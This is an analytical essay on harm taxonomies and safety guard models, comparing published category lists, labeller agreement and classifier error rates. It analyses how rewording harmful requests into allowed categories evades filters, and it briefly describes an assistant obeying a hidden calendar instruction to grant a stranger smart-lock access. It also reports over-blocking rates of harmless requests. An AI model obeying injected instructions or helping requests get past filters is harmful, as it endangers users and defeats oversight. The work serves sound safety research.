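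Longer definitions also help, at least when a language model applies them. Berlin and Swanda replaced one-paragraph definitions with detailed documents, including one of more than 300 lines on harassment, and had six language models label real chatbot conversations using each version. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations with the short definition of harassment, but in only 0.4 with the long one. Berlin and Swanda argue that human annotators cannot keep so much detail in mind and fall back on intuition.

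### Requests reworded to fit an allowed category

The calculations so far assume that requests stay in the same category, but a poisoner whose question about toxins is blocked can rewrite it as coursework. Suppose that r = 20 and everyone with a harmful request in C or D does this successfully. The filter still blocks 830 harmless requests and now misses all 200 harmful ones. With each missed harmful request counted as 20 blocked harmless ones, the weighted total of errors is 4,830, compared with 4,000 if the filter allowed everything.

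Usually only some attempts at evasion will succeed. If a share q of the harmful requests in C and D get through, the total loss at r = 20 is 1,430 + 3,400q, and dividing the category is still better than blocking all of biology as long as q is below about 76%. At r = 100, blocking only C and D gives a loss of 3,830 + 17,000q, compared with 9,800 for blocking all of biology, so the threshold falls to about 35%. Evasion therefore weakens the case for fine divisions most where the harm is most serious, which is a reason for a developer to accept a broad block on dangerous biology that would be excessive for spam.

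Experience with tax law suggests that more detail is sometimes the right response to evasion. Taxpayers devise elaborate schemes to get round simple rules, and Kaplow points out that a more complex code may cost less overall if it stops them. A developer could likewise add a subcategory for toxin questions disguised as homework, though this works only if the classifier can recognise the disguise.

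### What legal theory found about precise rules

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem for decades. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, analysed the making of legal rules in terms of costs and benefits, and Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, loosely adapted their scheme in 1983. Diver compares three ways to write a rule on when airline pilots must retire:

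- Nobody may fly after turning 60.
- Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- Nobody may fly whose age, eyesight, blood pressure, experience and other measurements match a combination listed in a set of tables.

The first rule is easy to apply, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones in the air. The second is close to what the rule-maker wants, but people will interpret it differently. The third may sort pilots accurately but is laborious to use. Diver's terms for the qualities involved are transparency (the words have an agreed meaning), congruence (the results match the aim) and accessibility (the rule is easy to apply). He suggests measuring them by giving people test cases and recording how often they agree with one another, how often they give the answer the rule-maker intended, and how long they take. Developers who test their labellers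 for consistency and accuracy are measuring transparency and congruence.

According to Diver, a rule's precision affects how many people comply, how many cases it wrongly includes or leaves out, and the cost of writing and applying it. More precise wording reduces mistakes in applying the rule but adds mistakes in writing it, because nobody can foresee every case. Diver concludes that the best degree of precision "varies from rule to rule". He expects flexible or intricate rules where misclassification is especially harmful, and simple ones where officials have to decide many cases.

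Kaplow (1995), in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, focuses on the people who must follow the rules. Complex rules control behaviour better because they can treat different acts differently, but they are harder to learn and apply, and some people won't bother to learn them. According to Kaplow's survey, detail is most valuable when information is easy to get and the harm done by different people's acts varies widely. Similarly, dividing the category in the biology example helps because the harmful share ranges from 0% in A to 80% in D. If every subcategory had a share of 2%, dividing it would not help.

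Mahoney and Sanchirico observe in *General and Specific Legal Rules* that a rule tailored to one activity can make good use of facts about that activity, but that the rule-maker usually gets those facts from the people being regulated, who may try to shape the rule in their own interest. An AI company faces a mild version of this problem when it asks biologists which requests are routine.

Guard models differ from laws in several ways. In Kaplow's model, much of the benefit of precision comes from people learning the rule and changing what they do, whereas a guard model blocks a request whether or not the user has read the policy. Kaplow does allow that when a decision governs future conduct, as with a licence, precision is more valuable and it matters less whether people know the details. A guard model is closer to a licensing office than to a criminal court, although it handles far more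 cases.

In Diver's account, a heavy caseload favours simple rules because detailed ones take officials too long to apply. Language models weaken that argument, since they can read a 300-line definition for every conversation. The smallest models still have trouble applying such definitions. In Berlin and Swanda's tests, 93% of GPT-5.4 Nano's disagreements with Claude Opus 4.6 were cases where Nano flagged too much, often because it matched harmful keywords and ignored the exceptions that followed.

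Diver expects a transparent law to discourage evasion because officials can enforce it easily. With a filter, however, a clear and well-known boundary helps attackers work out how to reword their requests to avoid being blocked.

Courts also have ways to correct a badly drawn line. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out that appeals and precedent limit how far judges can differ over an ambiguous law, while developers who train models on written principles have no comparable safeguards. They tested two substitutes on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations: rewriting ambiguous rules, and telling models which method of interpretation to use. Both made the judgements of a panel of models more consistent. But readers can also consistently apply a bad rule, such as a ban on pilots whose surnames end in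 a vowel, which is Diver's example of a perfectly transparent rule.

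## Whether published harm taxonomies agree on their categories

If harm has natural units, people who write taxonomies independently should arrive at similar lists. There are plenty of lists to compare, since Ai2's directory *26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* alone links to 26.

### Where the divisions come from

Some taxonomies are based on laws or company policies. *CHILLGuard* takes its categories from Chinese regulations on online content and generative AI, and from China's Civil Code. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract safety rules from official documents in 13 jurisdictions and group them into categories. The AIR 2024 taxonomy combines government regulations with company policies and has four levels. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), a set of safety tests, also follows company policies but has only six categories.

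A working group at MLCommons, an industry consortium that writes benchmarks, drew up its list of hazard categories. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024) lists 13, and the later AILuminate standard has 12.

Other lists began as a way to organise tests or data. Anthropic sorted attacks on its own models under 20 tags, including "Other" and "N/A". *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) adopts the categories of ALERT, an earlier benchmark, on the grounds that strict and changing regulation calls for fine divisions. *AEGIS2.0*, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, adds 9 finer categories to 12 broad ones.

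More recent projects have built their categories with software or from earlier lists. An AI agent generated the three levels of categories in *SafetyFlow* (2025). *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) merged the categories of nine datasets into a benchmark called GuardZoo. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) clustered the names of existing categories by meaning. *Shieldstral* (2026), which describes a safety classifier from the company Mistral, has one taxonomy for training and another for testing.

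| Taxonomy | Year | Maker | Categories at each level | Source of the divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming tags | 2022 | Anthropic | 20 | Attacks on Anthropic's models |
| ALERT | 2024 | Tedeschi and colleagues | 6, 32 | Safety analysis and policy |
| Version 0.5 | 2024 | MLCommons | 13, with subcategories | Working group |
| AIR 2024 | 2024 | University and company researchers | 4, 16, 45, 314 | Laws and company policies |
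| HELM Safety | 2024 | Stanford CRFM | 6 | Company policies |
| AILuminate | 2025 | MLCommons | 12 | Successor to version 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | Meta | The MLCommons hazards | MLCommons |
| *AEGIS2.0* | 2025 | NVIDIA | 12, plus 9 finer ones | Needs of different users |
| *SafetyFlow* | 2025 | An AI agent | 7, 51, 265 | Automatic generation |
| *CHILLGuard* | 2026 | Tsinghua University and others | 5, 31 | Chinese regulation |
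| BabelSafe | 2026 | Zhao and colleagues | From 6 (Turkish) to 29 (Chinese), plus rules | Regulation in 13 jurisdictions |
| GuardZoo | 2026 | Mo and colleagues | 15 | Nine datasets |
| PsychoSafe | 2026 | Barmina and colleagues | 17 | Clustering of category names |
| *Shieldstral*, training | 2026 | Mistral | 11 at the top, 73 at the bottom | 11 earlier taxonomies |
| *Shieldstral*, testing | 2026 | Mistral | 12, 26, 52 | Written from scratch |

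The taxonomies have between 4 and 29 categories at their broadest level and between 6 and 314 at their finest, or up to 2,940 if HaloGuard's subcategories count. Even taxonomies with the same number of categories can have different ones. AILuminate and Shieldstral's testing taxonomy both have 12 at the broadest level, but only Shieldstral's has separate categories for political harm, drug crimes and environmental harm.

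Zhao and colleagues' lists are the easiest to compare because one method produced them all. Chinese sources gave 29 categories, French 19, Dutch 10, Korean 7 and Turkish 6. Random variation in the extraction is unlikely to explain the gaps, because the researchers reran the process five times for five languages, and every category and 98.6% of the rules kept their meaning, according to checks with two other language models. The number of categories therefore depends heavily on how officials wrote the documents. The EU's AI Act applies in both France and the Netherlands, yet the French sources gave nearly twice as many categories as the Dutch.

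### Hate speech and weapons in different lists

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a post urging employers not to hire members of an ethnic minority. Under the MLCommons definitions, which *SalamahBench* prints in full, the post is hate speech because that category includes promoting discrimination. Anthropic's tags separate discrimination from hate speech. HELM Safety has categories for discrimination and harassment but none for hate speech.

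*CHILLGuard* divides discrimination by its target: ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health and "other". It lists promoting ethnic hatred as a category under a different heading, violations of core socialist values, alongside subversion and separatism. A post attacking an ethnic group could plausibly go under either heading.

| Taxonomy | Hate speech | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
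| AILuminate | One category, including discrimination | One, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| HELM Safety | No category of its own | No category of its own |
| *CHILLGuard* | Nine kinds of discrimination, with ethnic hatred elsewhere | No category of its own |
| Mo and colleagues | One, with discrimination and harassment | Merged with physical harm and drugs |
| Barmina and colleagues | One, with stereotyping and harassment | One, for weapons of every type |
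| *Shieldstral*, training | Part of a group of 15 categories | Guns and illegal weapons; indiscriminate weapons |
| *Shieldstral*, testing | Hate speech, discrimination, bullying and personal attacks | Conventional weapons; weapons of mass destruction |

The taxonomies agree even less on weapons. The MLCommons weapons category covers only weapons that kill indiscriminately, so a request for help building an untraceable gun has to go under one of the crime categories. In CHILLGuard, the same request would probably fall under "other content prohibited by laws and regulations". Four of CHILLGuard's 31 categories are such catch-alls, which let a taxonomy cover everything without settling how to divide the remaining harms.

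The best candidate for a natural boundary here is between guns and weapons of mass destruction, because they differ in how they work and how many people they can kill. Both Shieldstral taxonomies separate the two, although they place the line differently, but Barmina and colleagues' clustering grouped them together.

### Attempts to merge the lists

Rastegar, Hangya and colleagues (2026) say in *A Taxonomy of Safety* that safety benchmarks are hard to compare because some cover only part of the subject and they differ in granularity, definitions and names. They harmonised existing resources into a two-level taxonomy, then translated datasets covering every top-level category into French, German, Italian and Spanish. Native speakers reviewed a sample of the translations and found no major cultural mismatches.

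That is good evidence that the categories remain usable for translated English prompts, but weaker evidence that they are natural, because English-language categories had already shaped the material the reviewers judged. A French team working from French sources might have divided the subject differently.

Anyone who merges taxonomies needs a rule for when two categories count as one. Mo and colleagues first combined categories with similar meanings, such as "violence and physical harm" from one dataset and "violence, aiding and abetting" from another. This left 19 categories. They then combined categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, which left 15.

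How often two harms occur together depends on the data as well as on the harms. Slurs and calls for discrimination may often appear in the same online comment, but a lender can discriminate without using a slur, so a dataset about lending could support keeping the two categories apart. Mo and colleagues also can't have considered only co-occurrence, because they kept child abuse separate even though it is the sole label on only 70 of their 16,423 unsafe examples. They presumably did so because it is so serious.

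Even after the merging, 35% of the unsafe examples belong to more than one category. In one example, a user asks an AI assistant for the details of a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to give a stranger permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the assistant obeys. Mo and colleagues label this as a failure of agent safety, a cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour. The first label describes the type of system, the second the method and the third the moral character of the act, so dividing any one of them more finely would not remove the overlap.

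Barmina and colleagues tried to derive the groups from the data. They collected the most specific category names available from 16 benchmarks, including ALERT and SORRY-Bench, a widely used test of refusals. They added the names from the two MLCommons taxonomies and the original Llama Guard taxonomy. They used a language model to turn each name into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then reduced the embeddings to fewer dimensions and searched for dense clusters.

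The clustering program isn't told how many groups to find, so it could in principle reveal a natural number, but the number it found depended on its settings. Barmina and colleagues tried 672 combinations of settings, looking for one that left few names unassigned and gave about 15 to 20 clusters, a target based on the granularity of earlier taxonomies. They also inspected the clusters before choosing. The 17 clusters they list are therefore not independent support for taxonomies of that size.

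The method also favours categories that many people have already named. The final settings required at least seven names per cluster, so a harm that appeared in only two or three lists could not form its own cluster. Because the program grouped names instead of prompts, it produced clusters called "harm", "illegal" and "crimes (general)", which are collections of vague labels more than types of harm.

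*Shieldstral* uses two taxonomies that divide harms differently. Mistral's researchers merged 11 existing taxonomies for training and wrote a new one to test whether the classifier could apply categories it had not seen. Ten of the 12 broadest testing categories have a loose counterpart in the training taxonomy, but none of the 52 finest matches a training category one to one.

Some of the differences are in granularity. The training taxonomy's 15 categories for hate and harassment correspond to 4 in the testing taxonomy, while its 2 privacy categories correspond to 4. Other differences are in the criterion used to divide the material. The training taxonomy divides sexual material by how explicit it is, and the testing taxonomy divides it by whether the people involved consented. Adding finer levels of explicitness would not separate the material by consent, because a very explicit scene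 can be consensual and a mild one can depict harassment.

The mismatch shows that the same subject can be finely divided in several workable ways, but not that people working independently would disagree, since the researchers made the taxonomies different on purpose. The match between the top-level categories is also weak evidence of agreement, because two broad categories can correspond loosely while differing in much of their content.

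The testing taxonomy is a clear example of chosen granularity. Its makers required exactly two categories in every subcategory so that each category would have a close neighbour to test against, so 26 subcategories had to produce 52 categories. The rule also produced some odd pairs, such as genocide and violent threats under "Mass violence", although a threat can be against one person.

### Which categories recur, and why

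Violence, sexual content, and hate or discrimination appear in some form in AILuminate, CHILLGuard, GuardZoo, PsychoSafe and both Shieldstral taxonomies. Self-harm is in all of these except CHILLGuard, whose nearest category covers endangering the health of *others*.

Many other categories depend on who made the list and for what:

- *CHILLGuard* covers subversion of state power, unfair competition using algorithms, and answers that are too unreliable to help the user.
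- AILuminate has a category for unqualified medical, legal or financial advice.
- *SafetyFlow* puts "anthropomorphism of chatbot" under human rights, next to defamation and self-injury.
- Mo and colleagues include agent safety, which matters only for systems that can take actions.

Much of the recurrence comes from copying. Llama Guard 4 and SalamahBench use the MLCommons hazards, and the names of those hazards were among the labels that Barmina and colleagues clustered. Shieldstral's training taxonomy also appears to borrow from MLCommons, since it includes the category names "Indiscriminate Weapons" and "Non-Violent Crimes". When the Shieldstral team started from scratch, it wrote "WMDs" instead of "Indiscriminate Weapons".

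Shared omissions can also result from copying. SALAD-Bench combined eight earlier benchmarks but covered only 32 of the 45 categories at AIR 2024's third level. Of the 45, 21 were covered by at most one of three leading benchmarks. One neglected subject was the use of AI to make decisions about loans, housing and criminal justice, although regulators in the EU, the United States and China all recognise the risk. Copying may not fully explain this omission, because most benchmarks consist of prompts, and the harm from an automated loan decision comes from how a bank uses the model, not from anything a user asks it.

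The best test of independent agreement is to compare lists with different origins, such as AILuminate and CHILLGuard. Both have categories for intellectual property, privacy and damage to reputation. But these categories cover established legal wrongs, and countries coordinate their intellectual property laws through treaties, so the agreement could come from shared legal conventions.

Violence and sexual content are more promising, because people in any society have reason to care about them regardless of the law, but CHILLGuard and AILuminate still divide them differently. CHILLGuard puts promoting violence and promoting pornography in one category, while AILuminate has one category for violent crimes and three for sexual harms: sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation and sexual content. We would expect this if people broadly agree about what is harmful but divide it up for different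 purposes.

### How far human labellers agree

Makers might disagree about categories that ordinary readers nevertheless find easy to recognise. If so, labellers should agree most at the level where the boundaries are clearest. Raw agreement can't identify that level, because merging categories never lowers it. Two people who both choose "nerve agents" will also both choose "weapons". Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

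κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In an invented example, two people sort 100 requests into guns, nerve agents, fraud and forgery. Each uses every label 25 times, and they agree on 70 requests. Chance agreement is 25%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60. Merging the labels into weapons and deception raises chance agreement to 50%. Kappa then rises to 1 if every disagreement was between guns and nerve agents or between fraud and forgery, but falls to 0.40 if every disagreement was between a weapon and a deception. A rise would suggest that the boundary between weapons and deception is clearer than the boundaries within them.

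Even very coarse judgements produce a lot of disagreement. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) labelled 400 items from a chatbot training dataset as harmful, unhelpful or acceptable, then checked the labels with a second round. The totals barely changed, with 184 items marked unhelpful in one round and 183 in the other. But kappa was only 0.50, which with totals like these means the two rounds agreed on about 70% of individual items.

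*Paved with True Intents* reports how well people agreed when several of them labelled the same 225 prompts with one of four degrees of harm. Most disagreements were by a single degree. Agreement (kappa) was still only 0.55 after the researchers merged the four degrees into safe and harmful, partly because they had deliberately chosen borderline prompts. For *SafeAtlas-VL*, people compared pairs of items from the same severity level and judged them equally risky 67.6% of the time.

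Those two results are about severity, and agreement about topics can look much better. Annotators for *SalamahBench* agreed with a kappa of 0.84 on whether to accept or reject a proposed category. Reviewers checked 4,500 images, requests and responses across the 15 categories of SafeAtlas-VL and judged 94.3% correct.

| Work | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Safety Bundle* | Harmful, unhelpful or acceptable | κ = 0.50 |
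| *Paved with True Intents* | Safe or harmful, after merging four degrees | κ = 0.55 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Samples from the benchmark, compared with its labels | 81.6% agreement |
| *SafeAtlas-VL* | Whether two items from one severity level are equally risky | 67.6% said yes |
| *SalamahBench* | Whether a proposed topic fits | κ = 0.84 |

The table does not show that fine topics are clearer than the line between safe and harmful, because the studies used different items. SalamahBench also warns against comparing kappas for yes-or-no questions with those for a choice among many categories, and its annotators only had to confirm a suggested topic. When Mo and colleagues had three language models choose freely from their 15 categories, all three gave the same verdict and the same categories for only 62% of the 32,460 examples, and human annotators settled the rest.

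A fairer test would have the same people sort the same requests twice without suggested answers, once into a short list of topics and once into a long one. None of these studies did that.

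## How guard models behave with coarse and fine categories

A taxonomy affects users only once developers build it into a filter. To build a guard model, developers define each category in a written policy, collect or generate harmful and harmless prompts under each definition, and train a model to predict a label for each prompt. They then set the minimum confidence score at which a label counts. The chatbot's operator decides what a label triggers, such as a block, a warning or human review.

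A guard model can use coarse or fine categories at three stages: generating training examples, predicting labels, and making the final decision. *HaloGuard 1.0*, for example, uses 2,940 subcategories to generate training examples, predicts 75 labels, and gives one of two verdicts, so most of its detail is in the training data, where users never see it.

### Harmless twins

HaloGuard's makers gave each harmful subcategory a harmless twin. For each pair, they listed the words that harmful and harmless prompts share, and the legitimate subjects that a guard is most likely to confuse with the harm, such as forensic fire analysis for arson. A language model then writes a harmful prompt and a harmless one in the same style. The harmless prompt has to take one of nine legitimate angles, which include law, history, journalism and clinical work. The shared words are included because the guard could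 do well in training by flagging "accelerant" if that word appeared only in harmful prompts.

According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, a harmless twin can be defined only for a narrow harmful category. For example, the twin of "stealing passwords with a fake login page" is teaching staff to spot fake login pages. "Cyber abuse" is too broad to have a single twin, because malware analysis, password recovery and school lessons on hacking would all qualify, and none shares much vocabulary with every kind of attack.

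This argument shows that each example has to be narrow, but the category could still be broad. A writer can reverse the intent of a prompt whichever category it belongs to. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did roughly this in *POLY-GUARD* for a test set built on about 1,000 safety rules. They had language models write unsafe examples that broke each rule, then safe counterparts on the same topics. Fine subcategories still help with coverage, since a model given only a broad instruction tends to write the same few typical prompts.

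Twins also don't prevent every kind of over-blocking. A guard trained mostly on harmful prompts and harmless ones close to them may flag everyday requests that are unlike either. To prevent this, HaloGuard's training set also includes harmless prompts from 524 subcategories on subjects such as programming, health and daily life. Of the set's 1.26 million prompts, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a particular harm, and 17% are ordinary.

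### Whether the fine categories explain HaloGuard's scores

Guard makers usually report F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful) with recall R (another name for coverage):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They may also report the false positive rate (the share of harmless prompts that the guard flags) and the false negative rate (the share of harmful prompts that it misses).

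The smaller HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, has an average F1 of 90.9% on seven English benchmarks, with a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5%. The best rival in the comparison, PolyGuard-Qwen, is almost nine times as large and averages 87.0%. The larger HaloGuard, with 4 billion parameters, averages 92.1%. For this larger model, *HaloGuard 1.0* reports 4.7% false positives and 7.7% false negatives in one place, but 3.5% and 9.6% in another.

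None of its experiments varies granularity alone. That would mean generating the same number of examples from the 490 categories or the 46 policy documents, then training the same model on them. The rival guards do have far fewer categories, about 9 to 14 each, but they differ from HaloGuard in several other ways:

- They start from different base models.
- Many had much less training data. WildGuard, for example, had 86,759 examples, about a fourteenth of HaloGuard's.
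- HaloGuard has a separate confidence threshold for each of its 75 labels.
- HaloGuard's makers used the training portions of several benchmarks as models of style for their synthetic prompts.

The last difference may matter a lot. The smaller HaloGuard's biggest leads over its best rival are 7.9 points on ToxicChat and 7.0 on WildGuard's test, and its makers drew on the training portions of both datasets. Some rivals had a similar advantage. For example, WildGuard's makers trained it on WildGuard data. The smaller HaloGuard leads by 2.7 points on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which is not among its listed sources.

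Benchmark scores also depend on whether a guard's policy matches the benchmark's. HaloGuard's makers reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors against their own policy and judged 51.5% to be mistakes in the benchmark's labels. One such label marks "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Correcting these labels cuts the smaller model's false negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. But a developer whose policy forbids jokes about either sex would still count that prompt as a false negative.

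### One toxic category or nine

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in *Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents*, which argues against dividing hate speech into nine kinds for a medical chatbot. Researchers trained two versions of each of five small Korean-capable classifiers to sort queries into 20 clinical and general categories plus toxic content. One version had a single toxic category and the other had nine, which the researchers merged into one for scoring.

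| Average of five classifiers | One toxic category | Nine toxic categories |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic queries labelled correctly | 90% | 95% |
| Other queries labelled correctly | 83% | 74% |
| All queries labelled correctly | 85% | 81% |

With the finer labels, all five classifiers detected more of the toxic queries but made more mistakes on other queries. The researchers suggest that learning nine subtypes helps a classifier distinguish toxic queries from non-toxic ones but leaves it less capacity for the other categories.

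However, the two versions also differed in their share of toxic training data. The single-category training set had 100 toxic examples, while the nine-category set had 100 for each category, so toxic queries made up 5% of the first set and 31% of the second. The larger share alone could make a classifier label more queries toxic. Training the single-category version on all 900 toxic examples would have separated this effect from that of the number of labels. A wrong label also doesn't always lead the system to block a query. For example, eight of the system's categories are for safe medical questions and differ only in what outside information the chatbot needs.

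### A few severe topics, checked in two stages

Another way to keep over-blocking low is to target a narrow range of harms. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models generate the training examples from a written policy that describes forbidden and permitted content, a method HaloGuard borrowed. The first version refused 0.38% of the traffic on Anthropic's live service and increased computation by 23%. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of traffic in a trial that recorded its classifications without acting on them.

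That improvement came from changing what the classifier reads and how the work is divided, not from finer categories. Anthropic's researchers had the classifier read each answer together with the request, which exposes harmful answers that look innocent on their own. They also had one classifier check every exchange and a second, more accurate one check only what the first flags. In an early version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the pair used about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second on everything. The researchers later replaced the first classifier with a linear probe on the main model's activations, which takes almost no extra compute.

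Using two stages also changes the error rates, because the system blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. Suppose the first stage flags 99% of harmful exchanges and 10% of harmless ones, and the second flags 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 0.5% of the harmless ones. The system then catches 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 94% of harmful exchanges and blocks 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.05% of harmless ones. The first stage can therefore be very broad without causing the system to block many harmless exchanges, but the second stage cannot catch anything the first misses.

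Both of Anthropic's stages apply the same policy, and the first is broader only because its threshold is lower. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, describe a design whose second stage uses finer categories. A fast classifier flags content about a broad topic such as biology, and a reasoning model then identifies which kind of biological threat, if any, the content involves. The classifier would flag a biology student's question and the reasoning model would clear it, so the first category can be as broad as biology without the system blocking the whole subject.

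Anthropic's narrow policy has held up well under attack. Paid testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the final system, and none found a method that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. But this result is weak evidence of how a guard with dozens of categories would perform, since the test covered only one family of harms.

### Guards that read the policy

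A guard with fixed categories needs retraining whenever the policy changes. Some newer guards instead take the policy as input along with each prompt, so the operator can set the granularity. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard with 8 broad categories, 27 narrower ones and more than 80 specific risks. The operator can use all, some or none of these, narrow or widen existing rules, and add new ones. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard that offers similar control over a default list of 28 categories.

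PACT, the system described in *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026), limits an operator's freedom to set its own categories. It first checks each request against a fixed policy that the operator cannot override, which covers critical threats such as child abuse and violent extremism. It applies the operator's own categories only if that check finds nothing. Each of these categories leads to one of three actions: comply, guide the user towards something safer, or reject. A medical chatbot could then discuss drugs freely while still refusing to help with violent extremism.

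The game platform Roblox provides the best evidence on whether reading a policy is enough for a guard model to apply it. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained Roblox Guard 1.0 on 384,233 examples from several sources. They kept each source's categories instead of merging them, so that the model would learn to follow whatever list it received. They tested it on Roblox's policy, whose 25 categories include unusual ones like soliciting donations and directing users off the platform.

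| Guard | F1 on the Roblox test |
|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 55.5% |
| Roblox Guard without synthetic training data | 20.3% |
| WildGuard | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.5% |

The guard's high score depends heavily on having seen Roblox's categories in training. Nandwana and colleagues generated the synthetic examples from Roblox's policy, and without those examples the guard did worse than two models that had never trained on them (fourth row). They present the result as evidence that their guard adapts to new taxonomies, but this comparison suggests otherwise. The result for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, is better evidence that a capable model can apply an unfamiliar policy. The test can't show which categories are hardest, because several are tiny, including one with a single example and another with two.

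*ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that also reads the operator's policy. The model judged prompts about as well as specialised guards, with an average F1 of 89.2% against 89.8% for GuardReasoner, but it was worse at judging answers, at 73.3% against 84.4%. These figures can't be compared with HaloGuard's. Llama Guard 4, for example, scores 91.2% on ToxicChat in *ProGuard* but 51.3% in HaloGuard's tests, probably because *ProGuard* averages F1 over safe and unsafe prompts, and most ToxicChat prompts are safe.

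### Categories missing from the list

No policy lists every harm, so some harms will fit none of a guard's categories. Yu and colleagues trained their guard, ProGuard, to handle these cases. During training, they gave it either a list of 11 broad categories or a two-level list with 28 narrower ones, shuffled the numbering, and randomly deleted entries. When the right category was missing, ProGuard had to flag the gap and propose a name for the missing category.

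They then deleted half the categories from seven test sets and asked several models whether each harmful item still fitted the list. ProGuard's larger version had an F1 between 57% and 68%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 15% and 43% because it tended to assign items to remaining categories that didn't fit. However, ProGuard had been trained on this exact task, and its training data included material from some of the same sources as the tests, so it may already have seen harms of the deleted kinds.

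Naming the missing category was even harder. On a 0-to-100 scale of how close a proposed name is to the real one, the larger ProGuard's average scores on the seven sets ranged from 6 to 33.

A guard can often judge that something is unsafe without putting it in the right category. Llama Guard 4 chose the right category for only 25% of harmful items from AEGIS2.0, which has 21 categories, although its F1 for the safe-or-unsafe verdict on the same benchmark's prompts was 73%. On OpenAI's benchmark, which has 8 categories, it chose correctly 70% of the time. The two benchmarks also contain different items, so the gap does not measure the effect of granularity alone. Putting an item in the wrong category does no damage if the guard blocks everything harmful, but it would matter in a system like PACT, where the category determines the action, or HaloGuard, where it determines the threshold.

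### Scores vary by category

An average score across categories can also hide categories that a guard barely covers. Kang and colleagues extracted more than 400 risk categories from over 150 policy documents in fields such as finance, law, education and social media, and tested 19 guards on them. For Instagram's policy, the guards' average F1 was 0.715 on hate speech but 0.273 on identity misrepresentation.

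Training is a simpler explanation for this, though hate speech could also be a clearer category. Most safety taxonomies include hate speech, but few include misrepresenting one's identity, and some of the guards' makers may never have intended to block such misrepresentation. A guard's score can also depend heavily on the policy. Llama Guard 4's F1 was 83.5% on cybersecurity and only 5.3% on examples based on the EU's AI Act.

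Newer guards tend to cover more kinds of harm. Across 23 Instagram categories, average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first Llama Guard to 0.605 for the fourth, and F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. Over the last two versions, however, F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 to 0.734. Kang and colleagues conclude that a guard can cover more harms while getting worse at detecting common ones. Meta also changed the underlying model and the training data between versions, so the wider policy may not be the cause.

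### How often guards block harmless requests

Over-refusal benchmarks test models on harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest, a widely used one, has 450 prompts, including safe questions such as how to "kill" a computer process and unsafe ones for contrast. Roblox Guard's F1 on it is 86.4%, below WildGuard's 94.4%, so being able to follow many taxonomies did not make Roblox Guard better at judging prompts that contain alarming words.

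F1 mixes over-blocking with missed harm, so false positive rates are more informative here. They vary widely with the material.

| Guard | Material | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard, smaller model | Harmless prompts in English benchmarks | 4.3% |
| HaloGuard, smaller model | Harmless English prompts in a multilingual test | 22.1% |
| HaloGuard, smaller model | Harmless prompts in Indic languages | 68.5% |
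| HaloGuard, smaller model | Harmless prompts in Southeast Asian languages | 62.7% |
| Constitutional Classifiers, first version | All live traffic | 0.38% |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | All live traffic | 0.05% |

Anthropic's figures are low partly because most live traffic has nothing to do with weapons, while benchmarks concentrate on difficult cases. The difference still matters in practice. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful and HaloGuard's English benchmark rates apply. It would catch about 90 of the harmful requests and block 4.3% of the harmless ones, or 426, so more than four in five blocks would be mistakes. Its false positive rate on everyday requests should be lower, but even a 1% rate would block 99 harmless requests, more than the number of harmful ones caught.

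The Indic and Southeast Asian results show that fine categories alone don't prevent a guard from flagging harmless prompts, because HaloGuard's makers translated examples from the same subcategories into every language. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the results to a shortage of harmful examples, which make up 28.7% and 30.1% of the training data for those two groups. But the paper reports an even lower harmful share for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 25.4%, and the guard flags only 22.5% of harmless prompts in those languages. Something else, such as the quality of the translations or how well the base model handles the languages, must explain much of the gap.

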